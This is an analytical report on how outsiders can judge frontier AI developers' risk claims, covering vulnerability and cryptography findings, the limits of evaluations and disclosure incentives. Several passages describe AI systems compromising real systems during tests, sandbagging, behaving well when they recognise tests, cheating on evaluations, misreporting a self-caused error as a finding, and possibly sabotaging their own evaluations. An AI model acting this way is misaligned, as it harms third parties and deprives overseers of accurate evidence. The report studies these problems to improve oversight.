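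By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws in May and 629 of 5,087, or about one in eight, by November. Most of the evidence was therefore still too dangerous to publish seven months after the announcement.

By November, the dashboard listed 7,349 hashes, up from the original 15. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash stays on the list with a note, which makes wrong guesses harder to hide. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing therefore needs an old copy of the page.

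In April, Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in an unnamed program that runs virtual machines and is written in a language designed to prevent memory errors. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published on the same day as their article, records a similar flaw in Firecracker, a program of that kind. The resemblance suggests that the two flaws are the same, but matching the original document to its hash would settle whether they are.

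Outsiders can only partly check the claim about every major operating system and browser. The dashboard includes serious flaws in Linux and FreeBSD, and Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But the dashboard does not cover closed-source software, such as Windows.

The claim about exploits held up best. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because several published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored close to the maximum on older tests.

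Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a large advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one major organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million worth of use of the model to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Newport points out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

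The software library curl was an unusually hard test because its maintainers had already searched it thoroughly for flaws. Its lead maintainer wrote on the blog daniel.haxx.se (2026) that other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. This is a fair conclusion about curl, but Mythos Preview had fewer flaws left to find because it searched after the other tools.

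Semgrep eventually tested Mythos itself, through an Anthropic product called Claude Security. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers one type of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records. Mythos came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. The comparison is imperfect, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method than the other models and Claude Security looks for many types of flaw at once. Still, it shows that a model exceptional at building exploits can be ordinary at a common kind of security review.

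One of the accidental break-ins by Claude models provided evidence about real targets, which AISI's simulations could not. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June, uploaded a malicious software package to a public library during a test, mistaking the library for part of a simulation. In the hour before the package came down, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was at a security company, where the code stole login credentials and reached further systems. That company's system automatically ran new packages to scan them, so the model did not have to get through strong defences, but it still compromised a real company that it was not trying to attack.

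It is harder to judge whether Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, since Anthropic did not release it and nobody saw what would have happened. GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking as the early version of Mythos Preview, was released to the public and no catastrophe followed. In August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that later built working attacks on Firefox. The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of perhaps half a year on this kind of attack. The patching figures suggest that in that time they fixed only a small part of what Anthropic had reported.

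### HAWK, a result that Anthropic could publish in full

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a much better attack than those already known on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. A digital signature scheme is a mathematical method that lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review by the US standards agency, NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours and that the work cost roughly $100,000.

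Breaking the smallest version of HAWK should have taken about 2^64 steps. The new attack takes about 2^38, roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but their designers would have to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic published the mathematics and code that carries out the attack. As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders can check the result without the model. Here they can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. The company had also sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. According to The Hacker News (2026), they helped verify it. Their confirmation is particularly strong evidence because they had reason to hope the attack was wrong. However, NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate on 29 July.

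A second result was much harder to check. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack of its type on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. The attack covers 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it still needs 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect. Because nobody can run the attack, people have to check it by following the argument. The model found the method in a week, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

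Anthropic could publish both attacks only because neither threatened a system in use. HAWK was only a proposal, and the AES attack did not work on the full version that real systems use. The HAWK result confirmed that the model could do original work in cryptography, which made Anthropic's other claims about the model's technical ability more credible.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

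Five months later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

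The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was in April. A software maker can repair a browser in weeks and send the fix to its users. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm means changing every system that depends on it, which usually takes years, and an attacker who has recorded encrypted messages can read them later. Even naming the algorithm could help attackers, because knowing that it has a weakness gives them a reason to keep looking. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to attack AES, it barely tried because it assumed a better attack was impossible. It found one only after they insisted several times.

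But the public learned very little. A "weakness" could be anything from a slight speed-up to a complete break. Anthropic's July results ranged from less than tenfold gains against SHA-1, an old hash function, to the 67-million-fold gain against HAWK. Official descriptions also differed. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but will take time to arrive.

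Without the mathematics, outsiders have to rely on people who have seen it. In December 2026, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word, since the agency does not sell AI and belongs to an intelligence service that employs expert cryptographers. The confirmation is not fully independent, because the agency learned of the discovery from the US government, which had learned of it from the companies.

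The companies' own behaviour is evidence too. Both brought forward the replacement of their cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company that was only seeking attention would have little reason to do such expensive work. The earlier date doesn't show how bad the weaknesses are, since the US government was already urging everyone to switch to new standards. Other organisations can protect themselves by following that advice, without knowing which of the old algorithms failed, so the secrecy does them less harm.

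A hash could provide a further check if the company added a long random string to its message before hashing it. Without the string, anyone could work out a short message, such as an algorithm's name, by hashing all the likely names and seeing which one matched. Once banks, browsers and governments had replaced the affected algorithm, the company could reveal the message and the string to prove what it had known in December 2026. Until then, the hash would show only that the company had committed itself to an answer.

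## Why full access to a model does not settle how dangerous it is

If Anthropic and OpenAI published everything they know about their models, experts would still disagree about the danger, because the companies are uncertain too. OpenAI was running the test in which agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had the agents' weights and logs, but it didn't learn of its role in the attack until more than a week after the attack began. Even with full access to its own model, a developer has to infer from a limited number of tests how the model will behave when millions of people use it.

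### Elicitation and lower bounds

When a model breaks into a computer during a test, the tester knows that it can do at least that much. When it fails, the model may lack the skill, or the tester may have written a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or allowed too little computing time. A test therefore gives a lower bound on ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations cannot provide an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of a model. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to frontier AI development, but their argument does not depend on that view.

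In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes these results from ARC Prize, the test's maker. A tester with only the standard set-up would have underestimated the model's best score by nearly 30 percentage points.

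The same model can perform very differently depending on the software around it. Barnett and Thiergart describe a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of memory flaw. Another team then gave it better scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Its weights had not changed, so someone who had the weights and the first result would still have badly underestimated the model.

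The number of attempts matters because an attacker can often see whether an attack worked and try again. A model that succeeds one time in five will usually fail a test that allows only one attempt. With ten independent attempts, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10).

Testers also have to allow for sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples of the task, which can bring out the hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if people can supply the examples. Nobody can write examples, for instance, of a kind of software flaw that no human has discovered.

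Evaluators need to check even a model's successes, because a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the task or the test environment. In that case, the score is not a lower bound on the skill being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Still, a tester's failure to draw out a dangerous ability can be useful evidence about misuse. The tester only has to get more out of the model than a criminal could, not find its limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if testers can fine-tune the model or use a version without refusal training and attackers cannot. Full access helps a great deal here. If a skilled team with those advantages gets nowhere after months of work, an amateur with the public product will probably fail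 too.

The same result is weaker evidence about what an intelligence agency could do, since the agency may have more money and expertise than the testers. It also loses much of its value if someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers can then use the same methods. Even if the model stays the same, the result may become outdated as better scaffolding appears. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model acting on its own might use abilities that human testers never found.

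### What a clean result can rule out

For some risks, the question is how often a model does something harmful rather than whether it can. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

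The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a thousand clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a billion uses a day, that would mean up to three million daily failures. The tester would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to 1,000 failures a day.

The true rate may be far below the bound. But a model that fails once in 10,000 uses would probably pass a thousand trials, and it would fail 100,000 times a day if it were used a billion times a day. Society can tolerate that many clumsy answers, but not that many useful answers to people trying to build weapons.

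The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might write 50 scenarios and reword each one 20 times to get a thousand trials. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, the tester has only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble actual use. Suppose that 1% of uses are of a kind the tests never covered, such as requests in a language the testers did not try. All of those uses could fail despite the clean trials, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.3%, or 13 million failures a day. People who attack safeguards look for such gaps.

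A developer can run many more trials than an outsider and can build them from records of real use. Both advantages improve its estimates, particularly for common requests. They help less with a model that has new abilities, because nobody has yet seen how people will use those abilities.

### Evaluation awareness and monitoring

Tests are even less like real use if the model can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, warns in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests that rely only on a model's inputs and outputs.

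The effect on the bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the model recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − q))

If the model recognises 90% of a thousand tests, the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the clean result sets no bound. Testers do not know precisely what share of the tests the model recognises, and they would underestimate it if the model were good at hiding its awareness.

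OpenAI has this problem even though it has complete access to its own models. It says newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Decoder. Inconsistencies in a test's data or in the responses of its simulated tools can reveal the test. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs other AI agents that search for misbehaviour. A model that notices a test may not change its behaviour, but testers can no longer assume that it will behave the same way outside the test.

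Researchers with access to a model's weights can partly correct for its ability to recognise tests by suppressing the internal signals that appear when it does so. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access for this reason. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from that access, but OpenAI's experience supports Apollo's view that watching a model's answers is not enough.

Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from this text. It also warns that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the software for evaluating those same models, and that a model with bad intentions could have sabotaged the tests. This is not evidence that either model did so.

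If tests before release are unreliable, developers must rely more on watching models in use. How well this works depends on a system's monitorability, which AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

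Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), and other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had predicted that models would become harder to monitor, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from developers, government, charities and universities. The December findings are stronger evidence because they come from AISI's tests of models before release. They also give reason to doubt that access alone will be enough to judge how dangerous a model is, since a complete record of its visible reasoning is of little use if it leaves out the important reasoning.

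### Whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology

Even an exact measurement of the knowledge a model contains would not show what people can do with that knowledge. Developers and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Researchers can test part of this by giving some novices access to AI and others only the internet, then comparing their work. Two such trials from February 2026 had very different results.

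*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covered questions and coding tasks that people can complete at a computer. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of virology knowledge, they averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it. Novices with AI often scored close to or above human experts.

Laboratory work also takes manual skill, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with that too. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

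The researchers modelled their five tasks on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. Participants received no written procedures, no help from other people, and no training except in safety and AI use. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off, so those filters could not explain a poor result.

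Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable, because people who stay to the end of a trial may differ between the groups.

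Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

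Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI probably helped people get further through the tasks, even though few finished them.

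The models had looked more dangerous on benchmarks, where leading models were already outperforming experts on laboratory procedures and troubleshooting. But when participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more.

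The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended, and developers have since released several stronger models. The trial also did not cover trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can recognise a wrong answer. Even a developer with full access to its newest model would have to run a new trial with new participants and wait months for the result.

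### Test scores and real work

The gap between test scores and practical results also exists outside biology. Epoch AI measured it with tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about the same. On real work, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. Someone who knew only the benchmark scores would have thought the two models equally useful.

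*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities, when its own mistake was the cause. A benchmark question usually has one correct answer that a computer can check, so it would not catch an error of judgement like this. Developers may also train models for particular benchmarks, much as schools prepare pupils for an exam.

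The study is limited as evidence because Epoch AI is one small organisation whose staff both wrote the tasks and judged the work. They also removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the average leaves out some work AI can already handle.

A larger set of tasks shows a similar gap, though it is closing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released and that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Even a high score would leave some doubt about whether AI could do whole jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that tasks on this and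 similar benchmarks are well defined and mostly self-contained, unlike much of what people do at work.

A model that is unreliable at office work can still be as dangerous as its benchmark scores imply. An employer needs reliable work and may reject a report that is two-thirds right, but a hacker can discard failed attacks and needs only one that works. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so on a real network, however reliable they were at office work. Poor judgement can also make an agent more dangerous, as when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library that it mistook for part of a simulation.

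### Whether evaluation reports support their conclusions

Developers must use this uncertain evidence to decide whether to release a model. Critics argue that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have often done this badly, asserting that models lack dangerous abilities in biology or hacking without explaining how the test results support that claim. In their reports, the companies rarely say what score would have changed their conclusion, and they often give no human score for comparison. Critics also object to tests that can understate what a model can do, for example by allowing it only one attempt or withholding useful tools. They note that outside testers have sometimes got better results from the same models.

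These criticisms are largely sound, because the faults affect the claims that are hardest to prove. A single genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. To show that it can't, the developer has to explain why its testers would have succeeded if the model had the ability. Without that explanation, a low score could mean either a safe model or a poor test. Critics also accept that developers can easily publish their results and reasoning but will find it hard to design better tests.

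The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, recommends much of what the critics want. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls for proper elicitation, suitable comparisons and clear reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion about risk. It also describes three common ways to argue that a model is safe enough, each with a different weak point.

| Approach | Argument for safety | How it can go wrong |
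|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier model | The new model scores lower than one already judged safe | Testers may have underestimated the earlier model |
| Test of a bottleneck | The model cannot supply a skill that experts think an attacker would lack | Experts may have chosen the wrong skill, or the attacker may already have it |
| Simulation of the threat | People with the model do no better at a realistic version of the attack | The trial may be too small or use outdated models |

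The laboratory trial with 153 novices is close to a simulation of the threat. It also addresses some of the critics' complaints about developers' reports, because the researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, included a comparison group and published the uncertainty in their results. For hacking, Anthropic's April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview compared the model with its predecessor and described the tools it had. But that account was meant to show that the model was dangerous, which is easier than showing that a model is safe. The forum's guidance is voluntary and comes from the companies it concerns, so it is better evidence of what they consider good practice than of what they do.

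Some of the remaining problems are beyond any single company's power to fix. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed each stage of risk management and found several kinds of problems. In some cases, developers have not put agreed practices into effect, and publishing more could expose this and put pressure on them. For other problems, scientists do not yet agree on the right practice. Methods for anticipating misuse, for example, remain immature because a model's abilities depend so much on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better instruments to measure the safety of advanced AI, which the companies also need.

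## How to weigh what a developer says and what it leaves out

Developers' statements are often the main evidence outsiders have about a frontier model. What a developer leaves out can be evidence too, because a company with reassuring test results would normally want people to see them. How much to infer from either depends on what the company could gain by misleading people and what it would lose if they found out.

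### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their leading model. A company gets a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing the compute used in the final training run or publishing the results of risk tests when it releases the model.

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and how that use affects society. None disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. Outsiders need to know this to interpret a test score, because a model may do well on questions it has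 already seen.

The table shows the share of indicators that some of the companies satisfied in four areas.

| Company | Training compute | Usage data | Risks | Safeguards built into the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 22% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
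| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 26% | 25% | 32% | 37% |

A company can get a high total while disclosing little about danger, because only ten of the 100 indicators cover risks and built-in safeguards. Disclosing water use earns as much as publishing a risk test. IBM also has less to hide from competitors at the frontier. It put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4's final training run alone. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute were the least open about how much they used.

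The fall in the average is a poor measure of how much companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged less than 22 points. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

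Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to compile reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Cooperation affects the scores. After seeing their draft results, the 13 companies sent corrections and additions that raised the average by almost ten points.

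Individual cases are clearer evidence that disclosure got worse. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, and Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, although some people argued that the promise did not require a report on the day of release.

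The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, before some of the laws that now require disclosure took effect. But one finding probably reflects a lasting incentive. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do when they released it, but only four published tests of its risks. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could help someone who wants to sue.

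### How companies have handled evidence of harm

Other industries have faced the same incentive. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to identify four ways a company can keep others from understanding a risk.

- It can influence what research takes place and how, which they call information generation. The tobacco industry spent decades producing "evidence" to cast doubt on the harms of smoking, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* recalls.
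- It can control who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside (information visibility). In 2012, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia to the regulator.
- It can shape how far people trust the evidence (perceived credibility). *INDRA* (2026), which describes an AI tool for searching industry archives, cites internal papers from the chemical company Syngenta about its weedkiller paraquat, along with a newspaper investigation into a "secret push" to bury the product's link to Parkinson's disease.
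- It can avoid recognising the risk at all (information acknowledgement). In 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Each practice has a possible counterpart in AI. A developer that never tests whether its model helps people make biological weapons has no bad result to report. If it does run a test, it decides who sees the result and how to describe it. Ezell and Bucknall argue that developers may have incentives to do these things, which is a weaker claim than saying they do.

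It can also be hard for outsiders to tell a harmful practice, such as hiding a danger, from an ordinary failure, such as not recognizing one. OpenAI's leaders misread the early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in, and people outside the company heard nothing. They would also have heard nothing if OpenAI had understood the danger and hidden it.

The tobacco case shows how long concealment can last when profits depend on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to share evidence they had long possessed, and that a settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The report concludes that disclosure is not enough without independent verification, because a company can distort how people interpret evidence that is already public.

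The comparison with tobacco companies has an obvious weakness, because tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies keep saying that theirs might be. Some critics therefore suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger.

### Exaggeration and concealment

People who think developers exaggerate the danger suggest several motives. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes and rejects three. A company might want to advertise its product, since a model clever enough to threaten humanity should be clever enough for office work. It might want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or it might want rules that leave the business to a few large, well-connected firms, a form of regulatory capture.

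Some press coverage suggests that AI developers' warnings may serve their own interests. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) describes an investigation that accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of hyping the danger of "rogue AI" while building a case for rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. In the same month, the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggested that the companies' warnings might serve their finances and their political goals before the US midterm elections. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reports a security expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI are "pure hype", and adds that the company is presenting itself as more trustworthy than OpenAI and xAI.

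These critics are right that the companies have something to gain, and there is evidence that some warnings have gone too far. OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, and Anthropic's models rated as critical many software flaws that outside firms considered less serious. But these could have been honest mistakes. The critics have not produced an internal document in which a developer admits to inflating a danger, the kind of evidence that eventually showed the tobacco industry had played one down.

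Alexander makes three arguments in the companies' defence. First, experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Second, the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in AI. Finally, Alexander thinks these plots would be "incredibly dumb" business plans.

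The point about timing is the most persuasive, because nobody can have adopted a belief to help a company that did not yet exist. This makes it unlikely that the leaders invented their fears, but it does not show that the fears are correct, since those who expect AI to be extremely powerful are also the most likely to start AI companies. Someone with a sincere fear can still choose to voice it when that helps in an election or a share sale. The survey was about the long-term future, so it is little help in judging a developer's claim that a particular model can break into banks.

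The opposite suspicion is that developers play down the danger to protect their sales. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) bases this suspicion on leaks from technology companies. Documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, revealed that Meta had extensively researched the harmful effects of its platforms, including Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health. The paper concludes that technology companies routinely detect harm without disclosing it, punish employees who raise concerns, and avoid studying harms they suspect.

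*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI research. Companies fund much of the field, and an industry facing regulation has an interest in making the evidence look too weak to act on. AI Frontiers adds that AI companies do a large fraction of safety research but have become less open about their results. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that more disclosure would make it harder for companies to "pretend their models are safer and more reliable than they are".

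These critics have better documents than people who allege exaggeration, but these come mostly from social media and older industries. The evidence about frontier developers is largely that reports were missing or late. A company may publish a report late because it was hiding something, or because it rushed out a product before the paperwork was ready.

Both suspicions could be correct, because a company's interests differ from one statement to the next. A company that warns that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful blames nobody in particular and may impress investors. If it admits that its product helped a customer commit a crime, or that its containment failed, it risks lawsuits and lost sales. So we would expect developers to talk more freely about the power of future models than about faults in the ones they sell. OpenAI's misleading first account of how it discovered the Hugging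 Face incident fits this pattern.

Asking how a company would want to slant a particular claim is more useful than deciding whether the company is honest in general. Claims that go against the company's interest deserve more trust. For example, Anthropic gained little by disclosing that its models had hacked three other companies during tests, apart from some credit for candour and the chance to tell the story first.

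### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied what people should infer when a seller says nothing. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A sensible buyer wonders what the salesman's other charts show.

A classic result in economics is that buyers should infer bad news from a seller's silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces it to Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and others around 1980. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 tell employers their grades, employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of everyone else. Students above 2.9 then do better by disclosing their grades. That lowers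 the average among the silent to 2.45, which gives students above 2.45 a reason to disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst student has nothing to gain from disclosure.

If the same reasoning held for AI, outsiders could assume that a developer had terrible results about biological weapons if it published none. But unravelling happens only if outsiders can verify what a company discloses, disclosure has no downside for the company, everyone knows the company has the information, and the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. All four conditions often fail for frontier models.

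Cost is the easiest to analyse. Suppose that the safety of a model, as shown by its developer's evidence, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The developer wants outsiders to think the model as safe as possible, and proving its true quality costs *c* on the same scale. If every developer below some threshold *T* stays silent, outsiders will put a silent developer's model at *T*/2, the average of that group. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

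T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

Every developer with quality below 2*c* therefore stays silent. If *c* is 0.1, the worst fifth stay silent, and outsiders rate each of them at 0.1. A developer at 0.15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 0.05 after subtracting *c*, less than the 0.1 it gets by saying nothing. If *c* is 0.3, 60% of developers stay silent, including some whose models are safer than average. If *c* is 0.5 or above, nobody discloses and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

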